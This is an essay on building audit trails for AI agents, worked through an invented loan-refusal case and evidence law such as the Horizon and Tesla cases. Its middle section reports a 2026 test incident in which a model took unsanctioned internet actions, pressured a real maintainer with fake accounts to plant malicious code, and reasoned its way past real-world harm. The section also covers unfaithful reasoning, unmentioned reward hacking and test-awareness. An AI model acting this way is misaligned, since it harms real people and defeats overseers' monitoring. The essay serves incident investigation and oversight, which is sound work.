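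The short record can still reveal information about the applicant. Someone who knows when she applied might recognize her run from the times, and would learn the result from a tool name like "send_refusal". Someone who knows most of a text can also guess the rest and check each guess against the fingerprint, as with the hashed incomes. The lender could prevent this by adding a long random number to each text before calculating the fingerprint, and deleting the number along with the text.

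A dishonest lender could also delete inconvenient evidence and call it erasure, so each deletion needs its own entry, with the reason and the name of the person who ordered it.

Long-term memory makes deletion harder. If part of a run ends up in an agent's memory, Shah and Kathrotia want the lender to keep that part of the run's history for as long as the memory exists, so that an investigator can trace its source. An applicant's details could then stay in the store indefinitely. The lender can avoid this by not letting the loan agent save memories about applicants.

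### A key for every event

Bindschaedler and colleagues want an auditor who is investigating three events out of a thousand to be able to read only those three. Their recorder starts from one master secret. It derives a key for each batch *t*, and from that a key for each event *i* in the batch:

*K*ₜ = HKDF(master, *t*)

*k*ₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(*K*ₜ, *i*)

HKDF is a standard one-way function for deriving keys. The batch key yields every event key in the batch, but an event key doesn't reveal the batch key or any other event key. For the applicant's complaint, the lender would give the investigator up to 12 event keys. The investigator would decrypt each event, calculate its fingerprint and compare that with the fingerprint in the chain. If they match, the lender hasn't substituted a different text.

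This protects the other applicants only if the lender and the investigator cooperate. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who obtains the batch key, for instance by subpoena, can derive the key to every event in the batch. Because the lender's runs overlap, a batch of 100 events would contain parts of about 17 applications. Anyone who obtained the master secret could read everything. The researchers suggest zero-knowledge proofs as future work, which could let the lender prove that an event complied with a rule without revealing the event's content.

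### Deleting data by destroying keys

If the lender destroys the key to an encrypted text, nobody can read the text any more, even in a forgotten backup. Engineers call this *cryptographic erasure*.

With derived keys, the lender can delete the applicant's event keys and still derive them again from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a company therefore has to destroy or re-encrypt the batch's key material. By the same logic, the master secret can regenerate a deleted batch key, so the lender would have to replace the master secret too. Before doing this, it would have to make sure that other people's data stayed readable. If applications arrive evenly around the clock, the applicant's 12 events usually fall into two batches, alongside 188 events from other runs.

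A simpler option is to give each application its own independent random key. Deleting that key erases only that applicant's text, and at 32 bytes per key, a day's keys take up only 320 kB. The lender would have to look after the key store very carefully, because losing it would destroy all the evidence at once, and a forgotten backup would undo every erasure.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the company's retention policy and whether the remaining details can be linked to a person. In the lender's chain, the application number, the times and the tool names would remain. If any loan file matches that number to the applicant's name, a regulator could reasonably decide that the lender still holds personal data about her.

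### When a court wants the data

A court can order a company to keep data that it would otherwise delete. After *The New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI normally removed such chats within 30 days. It objected that the order made it break its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

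On 9 October, Wang approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve new conversations as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. In November, she ordered the company to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. Stein upheld this order too, in January 2026. The judges considered the users' privacy sufficiently protected because the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of stored conversations, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a confidentiality order applied.

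These users weren't parties to the lawsuit, and some had deleted their chats. The preservation order didn't affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI stored none of their conversations.

An EU court could likewise order the lender to produce other applicants' traces, for example to test a claim of discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a national court must weigh the interests of the people named in a document before ordering a party to produce it, much as the Canadian judges did with cockpit recordings. The national court should also consider measures such as replacing names with codes. Once the lender receives an order to preserve data, it must suspend any scheduled deletion that the order covers, including the destruction of keys.

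### A retention schedule for the loan agent

The AEPD advises companies to set strict retention periods for each category of data. The schedule below uses an assumed limit of three years for a refused applicant to bring a claim, but the real limit depends on the country and the type of claim.

**Invented example: how long the lender keeps each class of data, and who may read it**

| Class of data | Period | Reason | Permitted readers |
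|---|---|---|---|
| Timings, errors and other bare spans | 1 year | Exceeds the AI Act's minimum and stays within CNIL's usual range | Engineers, investigator |
| Prompts, answers and tool results, apart from event 9 | 6 months | Meets the AI Act's minimum; engineers rarely need older text | Engineers working on a specific fault, investigator |
| Bank statements and credit report | 3 years in the loan file, with only a reference in the trace | Avoids a second copy | Investigator, applicant, regulator or court |
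| Event 9, the policy version, the approval decision and the letter | 3 years | The applicant may bring a claim | Applicant in readable form, engineers, investigator, regulator or court |
| The officer's identity and authority, and the text the officer saw | 3 years | Establishes who must answer for the refusal | Investigator, regulator or court; the applicant gets the name; the manager may not use it for performance ratings |
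| Fingerprints | As long as the records they protect | Reveals alterations | Anyone checking the record |
| Old lending policies and agent configurations | 10 years | Matches the period for technical documentation; contains no applicant data | Engineers, investigator, regulator or court |
| List of who has read the records | 1 year | Exposes staff who look without a reason | Data protection officer, investigator |
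| Anything covered by a complaint or a court order | Until the dispute ends | Deletion would destroy evidence | People handling the dispute |

The schedule has no entry for copies of the officer's screen, because the lender keeps the displayed text instead.

A regulator is most likely to question the three-year periods, since most applicants never complain. The lender can reply that it doesn't know in advance who will complain, and that a fault like the old lending policy may be discovered only when somebody reviews past refusals. That argument is weaker for people who got their loans. The lender could delete most of their agent records after a year and keep a random sample to compare with the refusals.

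Three years may also be too short if a wrongful refusal falls under CEN's draft rule on irreversible harm. The lender would then have to extend the period or explain how an applicant could discover within three years that the agent had used the wrong policy.

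## Working out why the agent acted

If the applicant complains in time, the lender will still have the text of event 9 and can tell her that the agent applied last year's lending policy. That doesn't yet explain the refusal, since the model might have refused her under the current policy too, perhaps because it counted a one-off bank charge as a monthly debt.

An investigator can look for the cause in three ways. The quickest is to read the *recorded reasoning*, the text the model wrote before it proposed the refusal. *Failure attribution* uses the whole trace to find the component and step that made a run fail. In a *replay*, the investigator runs the agent again from saved inputs, usually after changing one, and checks whether the result changes.

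### Whether to log the reasoning at all

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents lists auditability among ten principles, meaning that authorized people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. The report asks developers to log reasoning traces as well as inputs, tool calls and outcomes. These traces should include how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. (It also describes regulators as converging on tamper-evident audit trails, which is more than Article 12 of the AI Act requires.)

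Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder. They object that reasoning text varies between providers and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers from logging it.

These objections differ in strength. A contractual ban is decisive for any lender that signed one. Variation between providers is a problem for a shared format but matters much less to an investigator reading a single run. Privacy is a reason to restrict access, as the lender already must with bank statements.

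Many companies can't log everything a model writes while reasoning. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were giving most customers only a summary of this text for their newest models. A company that runs an open-weight model itself, such as DeepSeek's R1, gets the full text. A lender that logs summaries should label them as summaries, since they may omit the sentence an investigator needs.

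The Singapore report's request for the influence of retrieved information is harder to satisfy than it looks, because influence is a causal claim and the reasoning text can be wrong about what influenced the model.

### How often the reasoning omits the cause

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a professor favored one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so an honest account would include it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

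Researchers trained models in environments with a known flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Suppose the lender's model mentions an improper influence a quarter of the time, and never mentions one that had no effect. Before reading anything, an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that the applicant's postcode affected the refusal. The reasoning doesn't mention her postcode. The chance is now

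0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%.

So the omission is very weak evidence. But across 200 affected applicants, a search for "postcode" would find about 50 mentions, enough for an engineer to tell whether the problem exists.

The models in this experiment are old, and they could have answered many of the questions without writing anything down. When a task needs pages of working, it is harder for a model to reach the answer without showing in the text how it got there. Still, the experiment shows that a reader can't assume the written reasoning is complete. Training that penalizes a model for what it writes in its reasoning can also make that text less informative.

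### Finding the step that went wrong

Investigators can compare each step's input with its output to attribute a failure, so they don't have to rely on the model's account. The *Who&When* benchmark (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) measures how well software can attribute failures. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the agent and step responsible for each failure.

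The benchmark defines responsibility through a hypothetical correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τₜ be the same run with the action at step *t* corrected. Step *t* is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0,

and the right answer is the earliest such step.

The researchers tried showing a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half contained the error. The best results were 53.5% accuracy for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Shah and Kathrotia cite the 14.2% figure as a sign of how poorly current traces support attribution.

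*TRAIL*, another 2025 benchmark, comes from the AI testing company Patronus AI and uses 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors. Software has to identify each error's location and type. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 11% of these location-and-type pairs right.

Better methods soon raised the scores on *Who&When*. West and colleagues (*Abduct, Act, Predict*, 2025) had a model infer the hidden cause of an error, propose a correction, and predict whether the correction would have made the run succeed. The method found the decisive step in 47.5% of logs from automatically generated systems and 29.3% of logs from hand-built ones, compared with 16.7% and 12.1% for their baseline. Today's models are much stronger than any of those tested and should do better.

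Working out why an agent acted is hard partly because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer the connections. Shah and Kathrotia also report that, in experiments with deliberately introduced faults, errors spread further in deeper chains of agents, and blind retries repeated the same mistakes. Records that link each piece of content to its source, like those in their own state-transfer experiment, remove some of the guesswork.

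In the loan run, the benchmark's definition selects event 8 because the applicant would have qualified if the document store had returned the current policy. But the officer could also have prevented the refusal by rejecting the proposal at event 11. The definition excludes event 11 only because it came later.

Choosing the earliest error makes sense for an engineer, because repairing it also fixes everything downstream. But it's a poor rule for accountability, because a reviewer whose job is to catch mistakes is still responsible for missing one that somebody else made. The definition also excludes decisions made outside the run, such as letting the document store serve old versions.

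The benchmarks also have the advantage that everyone knows the run failed, whereas someone at the lender first has to notice that the refusal was wrongful.

An attribution tool that is right a third or half of the time can still save an engineer work, because the engineer can start by checking the step it suggests. An investigator can use it the same way, as long as they test its output before including it in the findings.

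### Recovering authorship without logs

Sometimes there is no trace to analyze. The lender's agent might paste its assessment into a ticketing system that removes the identifiers, leaving a paragraph that either of two agents could have written. Nian and colleagues describe a way to recover some of the missing information from the text.

*Implicit execution tracing* slightly shifts each agent's choice of words as it writes, in a pattern determined by a secret key. The shift is too small to notice in one sentence but can be detected statistically over a longer passage. An auditor with the keys slides a window along the text, scores each passage against every agent's key, and looks for the points where the best match changes.

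With four to six agents working together, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Its reconstruction of the order of the agents' passages in the final text scored between 0.91 and 0.95 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. This order does not show which agent instructed which.

The results were much weaker in a test that removed all agent identifiers. The method's attributions were correct 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be correct 17% to 25% of the time, so unless the measure requires more than picking the right agent, the method's accuracy is close to chance and not much to rely on.

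The lender would also need to install the method before the run and control how its models choose words, which many providers don't allow. A monthly income is a single number, too short to contain a statistical pattern. As Nian and colleagues say, the method also can't check whether an action followed a policy or repair a record that somebody altered. It might establish which agent wrote the sentence about the applicant's debts, but not that a loan officer approved the refusal.

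### Why a rerun may differ

A replay tests a suspected cause directly, but running the same agent on the same application may not give the same result. Models normally choose each word partly at random, and turning this off does not always make their answers repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open-weight model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because the server processed requests in batches, and the size of the batch changed the rounding in its arithmetic. After they rewrote the relevant code, all 1,000 answers matched.

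Servers can also retain information that isn't in the request. To avoid processing the same text twice, a server may cache its intermediate calculations. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit in which calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the prompt. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Someone who saved only the prompt could not reproduce the changed decisions.

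**Invented example: what the lender must save to replay the refusal**

| What may have changed since | What to save |
|---|---|
| The model | The exact version that answered; the provider may later retire it |
| The text the model read | The complete input to event 9, in its original order |
| Results from outside services | The credit report and income figure as returned |
| The lending policy | Every old version |
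| The harness | Its code version, instructions and tool descriptions |
| Random choices | The settings that control them |
| The server's state | Cache and session identifiers, or a note that the provider doesn't reveal them |

The replay should read the saved credit report instead of querying the bureau again. A new query could return different data and might leave another inquiry on the applicant's record. The harness must also block the last step, which sends the refusal letter, or the applicant will get a second one.

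Because the results vary, one rerun proves little. Suppose the investigator repeats event 9 a hundred times with last year's policy and gets 96 refusals, then a hundred times with the current policy and gets three. Even if those three runs would have ended in refusal under either policy, the old policy made the difference in at least 93 of the 96 refusals. In general, if *p* is the refusal rate with the suspected cause and *q* the rate without it, the share of refusals that depended on the cause is at least

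1 − *q*/*p*,

which here is about 97%. Sampling error makes the figure less exact, but a few hundred more model calls would be cheap.

Replaying the agent's run with something changed gives the lender the best evidence about causes that it can get, and the engineer and the investigator can share that evidence. But it depends on choosing the right thing to change. If the investigator never thinks of the postcode, replays won't show its influence.

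### What replays added in the AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used all of this on a serious case in 2026. It was testing models on cybersecurity exercises, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. On 28 July, network monitoring, rather than anyone reading the agents' traces, alerted its security team to unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

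The investigators then went through the transcripts. AISI counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts, according to passages quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The attempts failed, and AISI (2026) says they caused no real-world harm.

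The transcripts showed what Mythos 5 did and in what order. They also showed that it had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, but not whether this description explained the attack. In August, AISI was still uncertain how far the model had recognized that it was acting against real people.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used replays to find out. The researchers went back to just before the model submitted its code and condensed the run so far into a summary, as the harness had done in the original test. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it questions about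 the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

A simple lack of information doesn't seem to explain the attack, because Mythos 5 kept attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 pieces of information added. With about four added, it usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Since there were 25 runs with all 16 added, the true attack rate at that level is probably at least 89%.

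When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in three of 25 runs. That is far fewer, so the text did affect its behavior, but it's hardly reassuring. (Operators would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where it might have more effect.)

Other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch between answers and actions in just three models. An investigator who interviews a model after an incident should therefore ask in several ways, and shouldn't assume that any answer shows what the model would do.

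The recorded reasoning did not explain the models' actions much better. Of the runs in which a model continued the attack, 11% to 57% included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm, depending on the model.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although plenty of human programmers have one. In 12%, it cited the year, 2026, even though that was the actual year. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and so that the model could carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favored conclusions that let a model finish its task.

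That explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers knew the maintainer was real when they decided which arguments were invalid, and Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, classified the responses. They also had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, and they describe their evidence about the cause as indirect.

The replays weren't exact copies of the July run either. The original summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which presented real people as simulated. The researchers replaced these with neutral wording before every experiment. The model still attacked, which is more striking without those words, but it remains unclear how much the original wording contributed. When a harness summarizes its own history, the model can end up treating an earlier guess as fact. The lender should therefore keep the text that each summary replaced.

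### What stayed uncertain

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the July run was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Anthropic's later models (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) did so in 1% of runs or less.

The later models seemed to improve, but they were also much more likely to write that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested.

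In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, which was true in these simulations. It might behave differently with real results. Any investigator who replays a run in a simulator, including the lender, has to consider this. However, a replay that gives the model only saved text from a real application should look the same to the model as the original run.

The conduct could be judged despite this uncertainty, because the actions were outside the exercise's scope whatever caused them. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic called its own model's behavior severe. But the investigators couldn't settle the engineer's question of what to change in training to keep it from happening again. AISI has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to the transcripts for its own review.

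The investigation depended on complete records. AISI searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic had to search far more after a separate set of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which its models had entered real systems during tests. That search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth case. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts with a simple filter and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This found the same four cases and no others as serious. If Anthropic had kept only a random 1% of its transcripts, there would have been a 96% chance that none of the four were among them.

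### Using the reasoning without trusting it

Järviniemi and colleagues say that reading the models' reasoning was crucial to understanding the incident, even though they couldn't verify it. That is a good reason to log such reasoning where a contract allows. Without the word "personas", they might not have known which information to change in their replays.

An engineer can treat the loan agent's reasoning the same way. If the model wrote that the applicant had a monthly charge of €240, the engineer can correct the summary of her bank statements, repeat event 9, and see whether the refusals stop. The sentence is useful even if it had nothing to do with the refusal, because the replay will show that too.

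An investigator judging the refusal can open an inquiry because of what the reasoning text says, but shouldn't close one on that basis. A remark about the applicant's postcode is a serious warning, and the investigator should rerun her application with a different postcode. If the text contains no such remark, the lender can't use that as proof that her postcode played no part. A mistaken belief in the text doesn't excuse the lender either, just as "personas" didn't excuse the attack on the maintainer.

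The lender adopts the stated grounds for refusal as its own when it sends the letter, and an investigator can check them against the file without knowing how the model works. If the letter gives an income below the minimum as the reason, the investigator checks her income and the minimum. The refusal is wrong if either figure is wrong, even if the model's written reasoning accurately reflected how it reached the decision. But correct figures don't prove that income was the real cause, so investigating suspected discrimination still requires a replay.

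Plausible reasoning can also mislead the people and software that check it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring software would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's invalid arguments made its actions look acceptable. A loan officer with 41 seconds to read a fluent paragraph in favor of refusal could be misled in much the same way. The officer would be better off with the policy's date, the income figure and a link to the bank statements.

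## Putting the record before a regulator or a court

The policy's date, the income figure and the bank statements would help a court as well as the officer. But the lender wrote the record that contains them and could lose a lawsuit because of what the record shows. A judge or regulator will therefore want to know where each entry came from and what the lender has left out.

### What turns a log into evidence

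Suppose the applicant sues, and the lender produces a printout saying that officer 17 approved her refusal. The printout is *authentic* if it is what the lender claims, a record that the harness made during this run rather than something an employee typed last week. It is *reliable* if the system that made it records such facts accurately. If the harness's clock was an hour slow, the log could still be authentic, but every time in it would be wrong.

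The printout could also be incomplete. It might show the orderly approval at events 10 to 12 but omit the old lending policy at event 8. The *chain of custody* is the documented history of who held the record between the run and the hearing. If an engineer exported the trace to a laptop in March and the lender's lawyers received it in June, the applicant's lawyer will ask what happened to it in between.

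Each side may also have to give the other side relevant documents before the trial, including ones that hurt its own case. English lawyers call this *disclosure* and American lawyers call it *discovery*. Hash chains and outside timestamps help with authenticity and custody, but they don't ensure that a company hands over a document.

Judges in much of the EU can weigh any document as they see fit, so the lender might face few formal hurdles at home. US and English law have more detailed rules on machine records, and disputes over those rules show how an opponent might attack a trace.

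### Certificates for machine records in the US

Since December 2017, two US Federal Rules of Evidence have let a party authenticate many machine records with a written certificate instead of a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, and requires a qualified person to certify that it produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, and requires a qualified person to certify that the copy matches the original, usually by comparing their hash values. Under both rules, the party offering the record must give the other side notice and a fair chance to object.

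In a US court, the engineer who runs the lender's recorder could sign the first certificate, and whoever copied the twelve events for the lawyers could sign the second. The applicant could accept both certificates and still argue that the entries are wrong. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, points out that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but doesn't assure reliability.

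An older provision, Rule 901(b)(9), blurs the distinction by letting a party authenticate a system's output with evidence that the system "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines the effects of repealing it. A memo to the committee had warned that repeal could have unintended consequences for simple machine records.

### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

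Neither certificate was designed for a machine that gives opinions. Under Rule 702, an expert witness who relies on an AI tool has to show that the tool is reliable. But no rule squarely prevents a police officer with no such expertise from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, according to law professor Jeffrey Bellin's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

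The committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 to close this gap. It would have applied the standards for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some said the problem did not exist yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said it was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

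In May 2026, the committee declined to advance the rule and redrafted it. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

The redraft would need another round of public comment, which the committee has not started. It planned to consult technology experts first. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium scheduled for October on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for at least three years. That may be optimistic, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing"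 the project.

The draft would affect only some uses of the loan trace. If the applicant offers event 9 to prove that the agent proposed a refusal, nobody needs to show that the agent's judgment was sound, because she is proving only what it did. If the lender offers the same output to prove that she was a bad credit risk, the lender is using the agent as an expert and would have to establish that it assesses borrowers reliably.

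For that second use, the draft's explanatory note is almost a specification for a trace. Under the note, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find the result unreliable, though the party offering it can overcome this with an expert and validation studies that show a low error rate.

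The committee has also drafted a rule on fabricated evidence, Rule 901(c), to hold in reserve. It covers text as well as video, so it could apply if the applicant claims that the lender used a model to write false log entries. She would first need to give the judge some evidence of fabrication, and a mismatch with an outside timestamp might be enough. The lender would then have to show that the log was more likely authentic than not. The committee sees little urgency, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with deepfakes.

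### The presumption in England and Wales

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. In criminal cases, section 69 of a 1984 act used to make a computer-produced document admissible only if the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, and the presumption replaced it in 2000, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

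A defendant who shows that the software may have malfunctioned shifts the burden back to the party relying on it. Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, calls this a low threshold in principle. In practice, the operator usually holds the best evidence of a malfunction. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* lists the main barriers as reluctant disclosure, high costs and a lack of technical knowledge among lawyers and judges, which together defeated hundreds of people in the Post Office cases.

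### What the Post Office's engineers knew

Sub-postmasters run local post offices in Britain, often as self-employed shopkeepers. From about 2000, they kept their accounts in Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu operated for the Post Office. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster make up the difference, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting.

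Fujitsu's audit store for Horizon, which was supposed to be the record for outsiders, held each branch's transactions under digital seals. The Post Office could request extracts for use in court. Fujitsu's support engineers recorded faults separately, for people repairing Horizon, in tickets for individual incidents and in a database called the Known Error Log.

A sealed entry could still be false. The seals couldn't reveal two problems that the High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found in *Bates v Post Office* (2019): bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts, and Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, in some cases so that they appeared to be the sub-postmaster's own.

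Engineers' records sometimes did show faults in Horizon. The judgment describes notes from 2010 about a bug that made receipts and payments disagree at about 60 branches. The people discussing it noted that it might affect ongoing legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. Seema Misra's lawyers hadn't seen those notes when a jury convicted her that autumn of stealing about £75,000. Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison.

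The Post Office resisted handing over the Known Error Log in the later civil case, arguing that it was irrelevant and that Fujitsu controlled it. The claimants eventually got it, along with very many incident tickets, and their expert used both to identify bugs. More versions of the log's entries emerged after the hearings ended.

In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect left defendants to prove that no loss had occurred. In many of the cases, the Post Office seems never to have requested the detailed transaction data. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

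The case is a serious objection to giving outsiders only a neat accountability record. The lender could store the refused loan's twelve events perfectly and disclose them all, yet withhold a ticket in which an engineer wrote "document store sometimes returns old policies". The problem is letting the company decide that such notes are irrelevant, not keeping them in a separate store, since engineers need somewhere to write rough notes about faults.

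A practical remedy is to link fault reports to traces. Each report could list the software versions and dates the fault affects, and each trace already needs to record the version of the harness and its tools. An investigator could then search for every known fault that might have affected this applicant's run, without reading thousands of unrelated tickets. The lender's rules on blameless reviews would need to treat a known fault as a fact the applicant may see, even if the engineers' discussion of it stays confidential.

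The Court of Appeal also described an attempt to avoid keeping such a record. In 2013, the Post Office set up weekly calls to collect reports of Horizon problems in one place. Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes. He warned that this would breach the duty to record and disclose such material.

### Reform so far

The government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. It proposed changing the rules only for evidence generated by software, including AI, and not for material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. An agent's trace contains both, because software generates the agent's proposed refusal but only captures a loan officer's typed comment.

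PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project, argued in its response for shifting the burden of proof, since even a software expert may struggle to explain an algorithm. The main objection, raised by the UK government, is that having to prove each device worked correctly could slow cases down, because computer records appear in a great many prosecutions.

Several members of the House of Lords tried to remove the presumption through the Victims and Courts Bill, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. One cited a letter in which a minister wrote that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, while Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. Another, Baroness Kidron, asked how someone could contest a computer's output "without having proper access to the system" that produced it. The bill became law with the presumption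 still in place.

The government turned to court procedure instead. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with those peers, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). It also warned of "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to establish in every case that a computer worked. Its June amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, apparently don't include the draft. These efforts also concern criminal trials, whereas the refused applicant's claim would be civil.

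### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In the Post Office cases, the engineering records contradicted the accountability record. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Florida, involved a dispute over whether a record existed.

One evening in April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and looked for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

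The plaintiffs wanted the data that the car had recorded around the crash. According to *The Washington Post*'s account in August 2025, Tesla said it did not have the key data, and the police had earlier tried and failed to get it at a Tesla service center. The plaintiffs then hired a hacker who knew the cars' software. He found the data in a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory, along with signs that the car had sent it to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla then located its own copy. The company denied deliberately hiding the data.

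The jury saw the recovered data at trial. Tesla argued that McGee was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which brought the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

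We can't tell from the verdict how much the missing data contributed, because juries don't give reasons. The jury also heard evidence about how Tesla marketed Autopilot and whether it should have worked on that road. But the plaintiffs would have had a much weaker account of what the car detected if nobody had preserved the computer.

Cars send crash data to their makers partly so that engineers can improve the software. Here that engineering record became the best evidence about the crash, and one company controlled the server copy. The plaintiffs could prove that the record had existed only because the upload left marks on a chip that somebody else held. For the lender, the equivalent would be an index of every record the harness has created, with each record's fingerprint and where it was sent. If an outside custodian holds this index, the lender can't easily tell the applicant that there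 was never a trace.

### Does the EU's new liability law reward keeping records?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects, and the injured person does not have to prove carelessness.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's software. Article 9 therefore lets a claimant who has made a plausible case ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, and a large set of unexplained spans would not meet that requirement.

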